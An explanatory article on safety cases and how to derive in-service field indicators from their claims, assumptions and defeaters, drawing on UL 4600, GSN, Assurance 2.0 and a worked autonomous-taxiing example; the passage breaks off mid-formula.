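# Deriving field indicators from the claims, assumptions and defeaters of a safety case

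## What is a safety case, and why must it be checked after deployment?

A safety case uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write one to persuade someone else, usually a regulator or a senior manager, to let the system operate. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write in *Safety Cases* (2020) that new UK systems in sectors such as defence, nuclear power and rail need one before they can enter service. Most statements in a safety case concern how the system will behave in use, and some may turn out to be false. A field indicator is a quantity the operator measures in service to learn whether one of those statements still holds.

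Researchers have since applied the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a safety case as a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. They acknowledge that they do not yet know how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system. The vocabulary and worked examples therefore come mostly from aviation, rail and nuclear engineering, where people have written safety cases for decades.

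### Claims, evidence, context and assumptions

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The firm Adelard, which developed one of the two common notations, gives examples in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* that range from the broad ("System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase") to the specific ("Unit testing is complete"). Claims rest on other claims, and those at the bottom of the argument rest on evidence, such as a test report, a reliability analysis or a record of past operation. Context fixes the scope within which a claim is meant to be true. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without proving it.

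The other notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association. In GSN, a claim is called a goal, an item of evidence is called a solution, and each type of element has its own box shape.

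*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024), from NASA's Ames Research Center, studies an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensors, and a controller uses the estimate to keep the aircraft near the runway centreline. The accident to avoid is a lateral overrun, in which the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. The paper's illustrative target is one overrun per million taxi operations. The fragment below adapts this example, using invented one-in-a-hundred figures to keep the arithmetic easy.

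| Node | Type in GSN | Content | Place in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal (claim) | The aircraft overruns the side of the runway in at most 1 in 1,000,000 taxi operations | Top |
| C1 | Context | Taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility, without crosswind | Attached to G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | The centreline markings are unreadable in at most 1 in 100 taxi operations | Attached to G1 |
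| G2 | Goal (sub-claim) | When the position estimate fails, a backup takes over in time in at least 99 of 100 cases | Supports G1 |
| Sn1 | Solution (evidence) | Results of the backup test campaign | Supports G2 |

Readers start at the top of the tree and ask why they should believe each claim. A line with a solid arrowhead runs from a claim to its support, so G1 points to G2 and G2 points to Sn1. A line with a hollow arrowhead runs from a claim to its context and assumptions. C1 and A1 are attached to G1 but also apply to everything below it, so the test results in Sn1 are good evidence only if the tests were run in conditions like those in C1.

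G2 alone does not establish G1. Suppose a sibling claim, left out of the table, is that emergency braking stops the aircraft in 99 of the 100 cases in which the backup has failed. Leaving other causes aside, the risk of an overrun is then 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million, the figure in G1. The multiplication is valid only if the braking figure holds when the backup has failed, not just for braking in general. If the wet surface that hides the markings also lengthens the stopping distance, the product is too low. The table omits this assumption. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, found that many existing safety cases also leave their assumptions implicit, so anyone who later wants to know what a change affects has to work out the assumptions first.

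In Adelard's notation, the same fragment would have claims, evidence and optional "argument" nodes that explain the reasoning between them. Explanations of scope can go in the text of the claim. The choice of notation matters little for what follows, although GSN puts each assumption in its own box, which makes it easier to find things to measure. Neither notation makes an argument true, and SCSC states that GSN only documents an argument that its author asserts.

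### How an accepted argument goes wrong

Engineers normally finish the safety case before the system first operates. Kelly and McDermid point out that the argument therefore rests largely on estimates and predictions of how the system and its operators will behave, and they think it "almost inevitable" that somebody will have to update it later. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) has a model argument whose top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe "throughout its entire operational life". But the guidance covers only the work engineers do before deployment, and leaves operational safety management to others.

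The system itself may change. Engineers modify a design to correct a fault, adapt it to a new task, or replace an obsolete part. If the airline in the example retrains the neural network or fits a new camera, Sn1 describes equipment that is no longer on any aircraft. Sometimes only the plan for using the hardware changes. Kelly and McDermid cite Britain's Magnox nuclear reactors, whose owners wanted to run them for longer than the original safety argument had assumed.

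A system's environment may change even if nobody modifies the system. Markings wear away, an airport repaints them in another colour, and A1 stops being true. This is a constant concern for components built with machine learning. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, note that a shift in the data a model receives can undermine the argument made for it earlier. The environment also includes the people around a system. Kelly and McDermid describe the buzzer that sounds in British train cabs when a train passes a signal at danger. The safety argument assumes that drivers heed it. If it sounds more often than it needs to, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex, and the assumption then fails even though all the equipment works as designed. For a language model, the change may be that somebody posts a jailbreak, a prompt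 that gets around the model's safeguards, on social media. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the response team then return to the safety case to judge whether the existing safeguards are still enough.

A belief may also have been false from the start. For example, the tests behind Sn1 may have included too few wet evenings to show that the backup fails in one case in twenty. Herd and Heinemann treat this as a permanent possibility, because test data are finite and nobody fully understands the conditions of use in advance. Operating records often expose such errors, for instance when a component fails at a rate that contradicts the estimate in the safety case.

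Engineers disagree somewhat about what a late revision means. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) describe the traditional view that an argument should not need frequent updates, and that if operation forces an update, the argument was invalid to begin with. That judgment is fair for the untested wet evenings but seems too harsh for the repainted runway, where the argument was sound for the conditions it described. Still, a team that revises its safety case every month may be explaining away evidence that the original reasoning was poor.

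### Practical drift

Some changes are so small and reasonable that nobody reports them. Denney and Pai use the established term practical drift for the gradual departure of everyday operation from the level of risk that the authorities approved. Operators loosen a protection slightly to save time or money. Nothing bad happens, the looser setting becomes normal, and somebody loosens the next one.

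In the taxiing example, the operator is under pressure to increase runway throughput. On a large dry runway in clear weather, it therefore allows aircraft to stray further from the centreline, or waits longer before switching off a doubtful position estimate. Either change breaks a requirement that the original safety case stated as a claim. Nobody sees it as a violation, because service has improved and no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai stress that this is an operational trade-off, not an attempt to subvert safety. They compare it to driving at the speed of the surrounding traffic when everyone is above the limit, which is not always unsafe but generally carries more risk.

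A clean accident record is weak evidence that a system is still safe. Suppose that loosening has made the backup fail in 1 case in 10 instead of 1 in 100. The risk of an overrun is now one in 100,000 operations, ten times what the authorities approved. The chance of seeing no overrun in the next 10,000 taxi operations is about 90%, compared with about 99% at the approved risk. Ten thousand operations without an accident therefore tell a manager almost nothing about whether the system has degraded, and the rarer the accident, the more operations it takes to detect the change.

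Drift also means that the documents no longer match the work. Habli shows this in his slides, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, with pages from the quick-reference handbook of a Boeing 757, first as printed and then covered in the pilots' own annotations. He also quotes the inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which warned of "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety".

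Not every departure from the safety case is dangerous. Denney and Pai accept that operators may legitimately relax some protections, and that performance can improve without harming safety even when parts of the argument no longer hold. Someone has to measure the protections themselves to tell which departures are harmless.

### The dynamic safety case

The proposal to include such measurements in the argument goes back to *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015), which aimed to turn the general wish for safety "through life" into an engineering procedure. Habli's slides, which build on the paper, present the procedure as a cycle. Engineers first identify the sources of uncertainty in the safety case, called assurance deficits, and match each to an assurance variable, which is something measurable in the system or its surroundings. They then monitor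 these variables, analyse whether the values have crossed a threshold and how that affects confidence in the related claims, and respond.

The new part was the response, which follows rules that engineers write in advance. In one of Habli's examples, part of an argument assumes that traffic density stays below some number. If the monitor reports a higher density, the rule deletes the branches that depend on this assumption, and whatever they supported then needs other support. A milder rule gives an engineer an urgent task to re-inspect the evidence for a claim when confidence in the claim drops below a set level. In the runway fragment, the assurance variable for A1 would be the share of taxi operations in which the markings were unreadable, and the threshold would be 1 in 100.

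Much of the procedure remained a sketch. The paper's stated aim was to identify the elements that a formal framework would need, and the hard parts were still open questions in the slides: how engineers should choose which deficits matter most, given that they cannot watch them all; whether Bayesian reasoning is the right way to combine confidence across claims that depend on one another; and whether the automatic rewriting of arguments needs its own theory. Nearly a decade later, Denney and Pai, two of the three original authors, added another criticism of this whole line of work. They write that this kind of monitoring can show which part of an argument has failed, but leaves implicit how much the risk has changed.

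Diemert (2026) reports in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* that engineers nevertheless increasingly treat safety cases as living models that draw on operating data. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to robots that work alongside people, but they say practical applications are still scarce.

### Leading and lagging indicators

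The indicators an operator can measure fall roughly into two groups. A lagging indicator counts harm or failures that have already happened. For the taxiing aircraft, the obvious one is the number of lateral overruns per million taxi operations. It measures the top claim directly, so hardly anyone would dispute its relevance. But drift can go unnoticed because the count stays at zero for a long time whether or not the risk has risen, and it increases only after an aircraft has overrun.

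A leading indicator is meant to show that a protection is weakening before harm occurs. Here it could be the number of times the backup failed to take over when the position estimate was wrong. Over the same 10,000 taxi operations, with the same made-up figures, the estimate is wrong about 100 times. A healthy backup fails to take over in about one of those cases, and the loosened backup in about ten. Ten failures would be hard to explain by chance when the safety case predicts one, and the operator would see them in a period that most probably contains no accident.

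Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the claim. A failed takeover is an early warning for G1, but for G2 it is a failure that has already happened. Interpreting a leading indicator also depends on the safety argument. Ten failed takeovers imply a tenfold rise in overruns only if the braking works as often as assumed in the safety case. The inference is even weaker for the number of low-confidence classifications, Herd and Heinemann's example of a leading indicator, because a neural network can be confident and wrong. Operators therefore have reason to keep both kinds of indicator. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, includes both as safety performance indicators, which are metrics with a threshold that engineers attach to a particular claim.

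## What does UL 4600 require of a safety performance indicator?

UL 4600, the *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, sets out what the safety case for a driverless vehicle has to cover. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit body that issues standards, published the first edition on 1 April 2020 (UL, 2020). Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, calls himself its primary author in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), submitted to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the panel that voted on the text included vehicle developers, suppliers, consumer advocates, assessors, academics and government officials.

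UL published a second edition on 15 March 2022. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third, which came out in March 2023 and added examples specific to trucks. In June 2026 the web store of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) still listed the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent, although in 2021 Koopman had expected an update every year or two.

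The standard is voluntary and contains no road test. It also sets no performance criteria or pass mark, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL 4600 standardizes the safety argument, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that it leaves whoever writes the safety case to define "safe". An independent assessor must audit the case, but Koopman adds that the assessor may work for the developer and that the developer need not publish the contents. A company can therefore conform to UL 4600 with indicators and thresholds that it chose itself and that no outsider has seen.

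### The definition, term by term

Section 16 of UL 4600 defines safety performance indicators (SPIs) broadly, as performance metrics related to safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, found this too loose because people tended to apply the term to measures that have little to do with safety. They define an SPI as "a metric supported by evidence that uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim", where the claim must belong to a safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, attribute the same wording to the standard, so a later edition may have adopted it.

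The metric is a value that describes the product, its design, the process behind it, or how well people follow procedures. It is often a rate, such as incidents per million kilometres or maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. It can also describe one version of the software, such as significant defects per thousand lines of code. For the taxiing aircraft, a suitable metric is the share of failed position estimates where the backup did not take over in time.

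"Supported by evidence" means that the values are measured, not derived from theory. An SPI can use a count of backup failures from the aircraft's service logs, but not a failure rate of 1 in 100 that an engineer calculated from a reliability model. Without this condition, engineers could check a prediction against the model that produced it, and the two would always agree.

The threshold turns the measurement into a true-or-false result. Koopman and Kane give the example of a camera that misses 1% of objects. Whether 1% is good enough depends on what the other sensors detect and where the vehicle drives. The comparison can be arbitrarily complex, such as a test of whether the vehicle's state lies inside a many-sided safety envelope. The standard does not supply the threshold, so engineers have to derive it from their own safety argument. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception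 for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives an example from the voting draft of UL 4600, in which a claim that the vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably needs at least a false negative rate (objects missed) and a false positive rate (ghost objects reported). The draft names these metrics but leaves the developer to decide what rates are acceptable.

To "condition a claim" is to make its status depend on that comparison. The SPI supports the claim as long as the metric meets its threshold. If the metric fails to meet it, even after years of good results, engineers record an SPI violation and treat the claim as falsified. For the taxiing aircraft, the metric is the share of late takeovers, the threshold is 1 in 100, and the claim is G2, which is about the backup. If either the threshold or the claim were missing, the share of late takeovers would be a statistic but not an SPI.

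Koopman and Kane say that under UL 4600 anything related to safety is in the safety case, and that whatever is not in it is by definition unrelated to safety. This rule is useful because it makes people writing a safety case include a claim for everything they think matters. It is not literally true of the road, because people forget things, and a forgotten hazard has no claim of its own for an indicator to measure. Koopman and Kane give finding forgotten reasons why a claim might fail as one of the main purposes of SPIs. A hazard that nobody wrote down can still raise the collision rate and so violate an indicator on a broader claim, although by then people may have been hurt.

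### What the clauses ask for

Sections 5 to 17 of UL 4600 contain the requirements for the safety case, written as numbered clauses with "prompt elements" underneath. These are more detailed points for the safety case to address. Each prompt element is mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended, or a pitfall to avoid. The table follows Ratiu and colleagues' reading of the standard.

| Provision | Status | What it asks of the developer |
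|---|---|---|
| 5.4.3.2 | Required prompt | Use SPIs to support evidence about aspects of the system that are difficult to reproduce |
| 5.6.1.3 | Highly recommended prompt | Use metrics to evaluate the safety culture |
| 6.5.1.3 | Highly recommended prompt | Estimate the risk left after mitigation from leading metrics, and recalibrate them against lagging results |
| 9.1.4.6.3 | Note, which the paper reads as mandatory | Link SPI data to the exact configuration that produced them |
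| 14.6.2 | Mandatory clause | Mitigate the risks of software updates |
| 14.6.2.2 | Required prompt | Consider whether an update to the software also calls for an update to the SPIs |
| 16.1.1 | Mandatory clause | Include SPIs in the safety case |
| 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 | Clauses | Define the SPIs |
| 16.2.2.6.2 | Note | Do not rely on lagging indicators alone |
| 16.3.1 | Clause | Collect SPI violations and metric data |
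| 16.3.2 | Clause | Use SPI data to improve the system |
| 16.3.3 | Clause | Use other data to check and improve how well the SPIs predict |

According to Ratiu and colleagues, the standard requires developers to define SPIs, collect violations, analyse them and respond. A developer that claims conformance must therefore use field indicators, but is largely free to choose which ones. UL describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and expects design teams to add to the lists of prompts.

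The provisions on configuration and updates guard against mixing results from different versions of a system. If the operator replaces the aircraft's neural network but pools last year's failed estimates with this year's, the old results could hide a deterioration for months. An update can also change what a metric means. If the new network reports low confidence more readily, the number of low-confidence estimates rises even if the danger has not increased.

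The note against relying on lagging indicators alone reflects how slowly accidents accumulate, but leading indicators help only if they predict accidents. Prompt 6.5.1.3 describes how to check this by comparing the predicted accident rate with the actual one. Suppose engineers infer from the number of near misses that a fleet should have two minor collisions per million kilometres, and the fleet then has six. Their estimate was too low by a factor of three, and they have to correct the relation they assumed between near misses and collisions. UL 4600 only highly recommends this comparison, which seems too weak for a standard that depends heavily on leading indicators.

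In *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*, Koopman (2020) groups the SPIs in UL 4600 into four types. System-level metrics describe how the whole vehicle behaves. They include collisions, injuries and deaths, as well as near misses and breaches of traffic rules, which cause no loss themselves but make a later loss more likely.

Other metrics show whether the measures against risk work as well as assumed in the design. Suppose the safety case allows for one corrupted network packet in a million, but the vehicle is dropping one in ten. The network is discarding the errors it detects, but at that rate some are probably getting through undetected. Or suppose a vehicle has two computers so that one can take over from the other, and the safety case is based on each failing once a year. If one fails every ten minutes, more than 50,000 times the assumed rate, the passengers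 may notice nothing all day because the other keeps working. But the risk of losing both at once has risen by the same factor, if the two fail independently and restarts take as long as assumed.

Metrics for surprises count signs that the vehicle has met something its designers did not foresee, such as objects that the perception system classifies with low confidence or keeps switching between two classes. These metrics are useful because they don't require a prior list of hazards. To meet the stricter definition, they still need a claim, for example that the vehicle meets unfamiliar objects at most once in a given number of hours.

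The remaining type concerns recovery from faults. A safety case commonly includes the claim that the vehicle falls back to a safe mode when something breaks. Koopman wants to know both how often the fallback starts and how often it works. If it works 90% of the time instead of the assumed 99%, it fails to handle ten times as many faults. If faults are also twice as frequent as expected, it fails to handle twenty times as many as planned.

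### Other metrics and onboard monitors

Companies track many numbers, such as fuel economy, that have no place in a safety case. UL 4600 practitioners call these key performance indicators (KPIs). Smoothness in corners is less obviously a KPI, because jerky steering might be a sign of poor control that also causes crashes. Koopman and Kane grant that jerkiness and crashes could be correlated, but they still class smoothness as a KPI because it is measured for passengers' comfort and its link to crashes is uncertain. By their definition, the same measurement would become a safety performance indicator if the safety case contained a claim about steering control, with a limit on jerkiness that engineers could defend.

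Because of this strictness, a team might discard a useful warning that nobody has yet linked to a claim. Clause 16.3.3 reduces that risk by having engineers use data from outside the SPIs to check and improve the SPIs' predictions. If a KPI turns out to rise before each series of near misses, for example, engineers could consider making it an SPI.

An SPI also differs from an onboard safety monitor, which tracks one vehicle while it drives and can slow or stop it. Some SPI violations also trigger such a response, but many require no action by the vehicle, and some can be detected only in fleet-wide records. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. If a vehicle has such an incident, its own data cannot show whether this is the one allowed, because at 50,000 km a year it would take 2,000 years to drive that distance.

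Fleet data can show whether the true incident rate exceeds the budgeted rate, but collecting enough data takes time. Suppose an operator has 1,000 vehicles that each drive 50,000 km a year, or 50 million km in total. At the budgeted rate, the operator should expect an average of one incident every two years. The chance of at least one in the first year is about 39%, so a single early incident is no reason to reject the claim. The chance of three or more in the first year is only about 1.4%, so if that happens the operator should suspect that the true rate is higher. Individual vehicles may behave the same way in both cases, and an onboard monitor would respond to each incident in the same way.

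A monitor can detect each computer failure and switch to the spare without revealing that the computer fails far too often. To discover that, someone has to count the switches and compare the count with the safety case.

### Why a satisfied indicator proves little

Ratiu and colleagues describe an SPI as an incomplete test for the falsity of its claim. If the claim is true, the indicator should be satisfied. It follows that if the indicator is violated, the claim is false. It does not follow that if the indicator is satisfied, the claim is true. In symbols, with C for the claim and S for a satisfied indicator:

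- C implies S, and therefore not-S implies not-C.
- S does not imply C.

A safety performance indicator can remain satisfied while the claim it monitors is false, as Koopman's suggestion for measuring missed objects shows. A vehicle cannot count objects it did not see, so he proposes giving it three different types of sensor and letting the majority decide. When two sensors report an object and the third does not, the third has probably missed it, and the vehicle can log the miss even if it drove safely. But if a pedestrian is invisible to all three, the vehicle logs no miss, and the indicator remains satisfied even though the claim that the vehicle detects pedestrians is false.

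A second cause is too little driving. In the example above, 5 million km without an incident would satisfy the indicator, but that result would be likely even if the true incident rate were several times the budgeted rate. A claim can also fail in a way that the metric does not address. Koopman (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update*, breaks the claim that a system avoids pedestrians into detecting them, manoeuvring around them, and stopping when it cannot manoeuvre. Even a perfect detection rate does not measure whether the brakes work.

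Koopman and Kane say that a true SPI "supports" its claim, which is consistent with the points above if "supports" means that it provides some evidence, not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the indicator was to catch a failure.

"C implies S" holds strictly only if the indicator is never violated while the claim is true. With rates, such violations can occur. If the operator above sets its threshold at three incidents a year, a fleet that exactly meets its budget will still violate the indicator in about 1.4% of years. A faulty sensor or a logging error can also produce a violation. Treating the claim as falsified after any violation is therefore a convention, but a sensible one, because it makes the engineers responsible for showing that an alarm was false.

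A vehicle can still be safe when a claim in its safety case is falsified. Claims near the bottom of the argument fail more often than those near the top, and other protections or spare margin usually stop the failure from spreading. Ratiu and colleagues regard each violation as a latent defect in the safety case that could in time invalidate the top claim. In the runway example, a backup that fails in 3 cases in 100 falsifies G2. The overrun target in G1 would still be met if the emergency braking were more than three times as reliable as assumed, but somebody would have to show this and rewrite the argument.

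### Aviation and the newer vehicle rules

According to Koopman and Kane, aviation used the term "safety performance indicator" for metrics from the operational phase and from the activities of a safety management system, which is the set of procedures an organisation uses to manage risk. They call the UL 4600 usage a superset because it also includes technical metrics and metrics from the design stage, such as the effectiveness of peer review. Their definition does cover a wider range of metrics, but it also requires each metric to be tied to a claim in a safety case, so an airline's metric without such a claim would not qualify.

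The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulation covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and two light categories, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. A session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes the new rules as relying more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

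The UNECE draft global regulation on automated driving systems takes an approach close to that of UL 4600. It requires manufacturers to submit a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and to report critical and significant occurrences once the vehicles are in service (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Manufacturers must also monitor performance continuously so that others can assess how the vehicles perform in the real world (UN News, 2026). The European Union's type-approval rules likewise specify which in-service data manufacturers must report to the authorities.

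A duty to report events connects field data to the safety case less directly than UL 4600 does, because whoever receives a collision report still has to work out which claims it contradicts, if any. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's draft guidance includes reporting templates with thresholds for critical occurrences. Those thresholds determine which events count as critical, whereas an SPI threshold determines whether a claim still holds.

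The UN working group is still discussing the question. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal would add resources on safety performance indicators to the group's material, including a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. The agenda for a later session, also on GlobalAutoRegs, lists safety performance indicators and the safety-case provisions as separate items.

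## Which doubts about an argument should be watched in the field?

UL 4600 ties every indicator to a claim but leaves developers largely free to choose which claims to monitor. A big safety case contains far more claims than anyone can monitor. Engineers can narrow the choice by listing specific reasons the argument might fail, called defeaters, and working out which could still prove true after release.

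### Confidence as the removal of doubt

This idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein applied it to safety cases in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), and engineers now call the method eliminative argumentation. A claim deserves confidence only to the extent that people have found reasons to doubt it and removed them. A successful test adds to that confidence only if engineers can say which doubt it removes. Goodenough's later slides, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015), define confidence as "absence of doubt".

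The 2013 paper expresses confidence as "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts identified and i the number removed. In its example, the claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The team lists six doubts and removes four, so its confidence is 4 out of 6. This is not a fraction, and it does not mean the claim is 67% likely to be true. If the team thought of ten trivial doubts and dismissed them all, the score would rise to 14 out of 16 although nobody had learned anything important.

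Goodenough and colleagues therefore care mostly about the doubts that remain. In the keypad example, the people whose errors were logged may not have been typical users, and they may not have used the device in typical conditions. Both doubts are about how the trials differed from real use, so records from real use are an obvious place to check them.

Defeaters come in three types, according to the part of the argument they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust a piece of evidence. An undercutting defeater is a condition under which the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is sound. The table gives one of each for the keypad and for G2, the claim that the taxiing aircraft's backup takes over in time in at least 99 of 100 cases. The aircraft examples are invented.

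| Type | Keypad: the markings are unambiguous | Aircraft: the backup takes over in time (G2) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Users made entry errors because they misread the markings | The backup was late in 5 of the last 100 cases |
| Undermining | The error logs are inaccurate | The clock in the test equipment ran slow, so late takeovers looked punctual |
| Undercutting | The people in the trials were not typical users | The tests included too few wet evenings |

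A rebutting defeater that proves true makes the claim false, but an undermining or undercutting defeater only removes the claim's support, so the claim may still be true. For example, a backup that engineers tested with a slow clock may still work perfectly.

### How engineers find defeaters

The basic method is to go through the argument node by node, looking for counterexamples to each claim, reasons why each piece of evidence might be invalid, and conditions under which each inference would fail. Inferences take the most work because their rules are usually not written in the diagram. In the keypad case, the unwritten rule was that if the team had dealt with every design error it had identified, the keypad would not cause entry errors. Writing the rule down makes it easy to see the objection that the team may have missed an error. This search could go on forever, and Goodenough and colleagues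 accept that engineers have to stop when further doubts are no longer credible.

People who wrote an argument are not well suited to finding its flaws. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. They also held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their safety case templates for autonomous systems, which they developed for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

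Checklists can also help identify doubts. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched twenty years of literature and sorted the defeaters they found into seven categories: logical fallacies, operating context, validity of evidence, requirements, system structure, adversaries, and uncertainty. Most of their examples concern small drones. One defeater challenges the claim that the wind where a drone flies is within its limits, because the wind may have changed over time without the pilot noticing. Another defeater is that a detector of radio interference cannot recognise new forms of wireless communication.

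The taxonomy is based on only six safety arguments from ten papers, because few safety cases are public. Its categories overlap, and its entry for unknown unknowns reminds engineers that these exist but cannot help find them. The paper warns that a fixed list may make people less inventive.

Language models could, in principle, produce large numbers of defeaters. In an early test, reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old, 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Two researchers rated each answer from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average was 1.40, likened in the paper to a grade of A. The model did best on the structure of the notation (1.125) and worst on the meaning of its elements (1.78). It averaged 1.35 on the seven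 questions that asked it to generate elements, such as a sample claim with a rebutting defeater.

These scores measure knowledge of a notation. The researchers left it to a later phase to give the model a real safety case and count how many of the known defeaters it found and how many of its suggestions were worthless. *CoDefeater* (2024) describes a method that uses language models to find defeaters and keeps a human in the loop. Gohar and colleagues reviewed that work and a similar project in their taxonomy paper. They called the approach promising but said that it covered only some types of defeater, relied on human judgment, and used models that were prone to hallucination. Today's models are much more capable, so these findings are a poor guide to what they could do. But a model that generates hundreds of plausible doubts would make it more urgent to decide which ones deserve attention.

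### Doubts that the team accepts

In the method set out in *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), writing any safety case includes a systematic search for defeaters. According to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), an engineer can attach a defeater to any node in the argument. Until somebody resolves it, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top, count as "unsupported".

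If a doubt proves justified, the team changes the argument and perhaps the system. If it proves mistaken, the team refutes it and can keep the record for later readers. The team can also accept a doubt as a residual risk, justifying in writing why its likelihood and impact are tolerable. The case is "closed" only when its argument is complete and the team has refuted or accepted every doubt.

In this scheme, a justified doubt normally makes a claim unsupported rather than false, because the doubt may call the claim into question without contradicting it. The UL 4600 convention is stricter, since engineers treat a claim as falsified once its indicator is violated. Treating the claim as unsupported suits undermining and undercutting defeaters better.

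Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, explain why some doubts have to be accepted. Suppose engineers design a system to tolerate two faults and have good evidence that this is enough for any expected mission, but a third fault could still occur. The engineers can estimate how likely that is and how bad it would be, then either redesign the system or accept the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that the engineers make this choice consciously and record it in the safety case.

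Under the method's rules, an accepted doubt receives the value "false", the same as a refuted one, so it does not affect the argument above it. But the team has only predicted that the doubt will rarely come true or will do little harm, and operating data can contradict that prediction. Suppose the team accepts the third fault because it expects it in only one of 100,000 missions. If missions with two faults prove ten times as common as predicted, the team has lost its reason for accepting the risk, even if no mission has yet had three.

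Bloomfield and colleagues describe defeaters as transient, meaning that they are active while people write or examine the case and are kept afterwards only as commentary. This works for flaws in reasoning but less well for doubts about the world, because a doubt that engineers correctly refuted before release can become true later. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI, partly allows for this. It recommends a quick way to investigate threats and vulnerabilities discovered after deployment, starting with the most significant.

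### Which doubts need watching

For monitoring, sorting doubts by what the team must do about them is more useful than sorting them by the part of the argument they challenge. A doubt is settled if evidence from before release resolves it permanently. It is accepted if the team knows it may be true and has decided to tolerate it. It is dormant if it is false at release but could become true later.

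Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example of a dormant doubt, taken from a tutorial on assurance cases. A father wants to be convinced that his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. One of the four supporting claims is that nothing is going on in Tim's life that might make him drive less safely than usual. This claim may be false next month, even if the father checks it carefully today.

The proposed rule is to look for monitoring targets among the accepted and dormant doubts. The team can learn something new about these from field data, but not about a settled doubt, because its answer cannot change. The table applies the rule to doubts taken or adapted from the keypad example, the fault-tolerant system and the drone taxonomy.

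| Doubt | Group | Does it need watching? |
|---|---|---|
| The argument that a drone's battery will not fail assumes that the battery works correctly | Settled by rereading the argument | No, because no measurement would reveal or cure the circularity |
| The keypad design that experts reviewed is not the current one | Settled at release, then dormant | Yes, with a check at every design change |
| More than two faults occur on one mission | Accepted | Yes, through the missions with one or two faults |
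| The wind changes in the region where the drone flies | Dormant | Yes |
| Somebody jams the drone's radio link | Dormant | Yes, although the attacker may give no warning |
| An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify obstacles | None, because nobody can describe it in advance | Only indirectly, by counting surprises |

The rule sorts most of these sensibly, but it depends on an honest use of the word "settled". Test results rarely settle a doubt completely. Assurance 2.0 recommends asking how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure of this, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is

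log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ],

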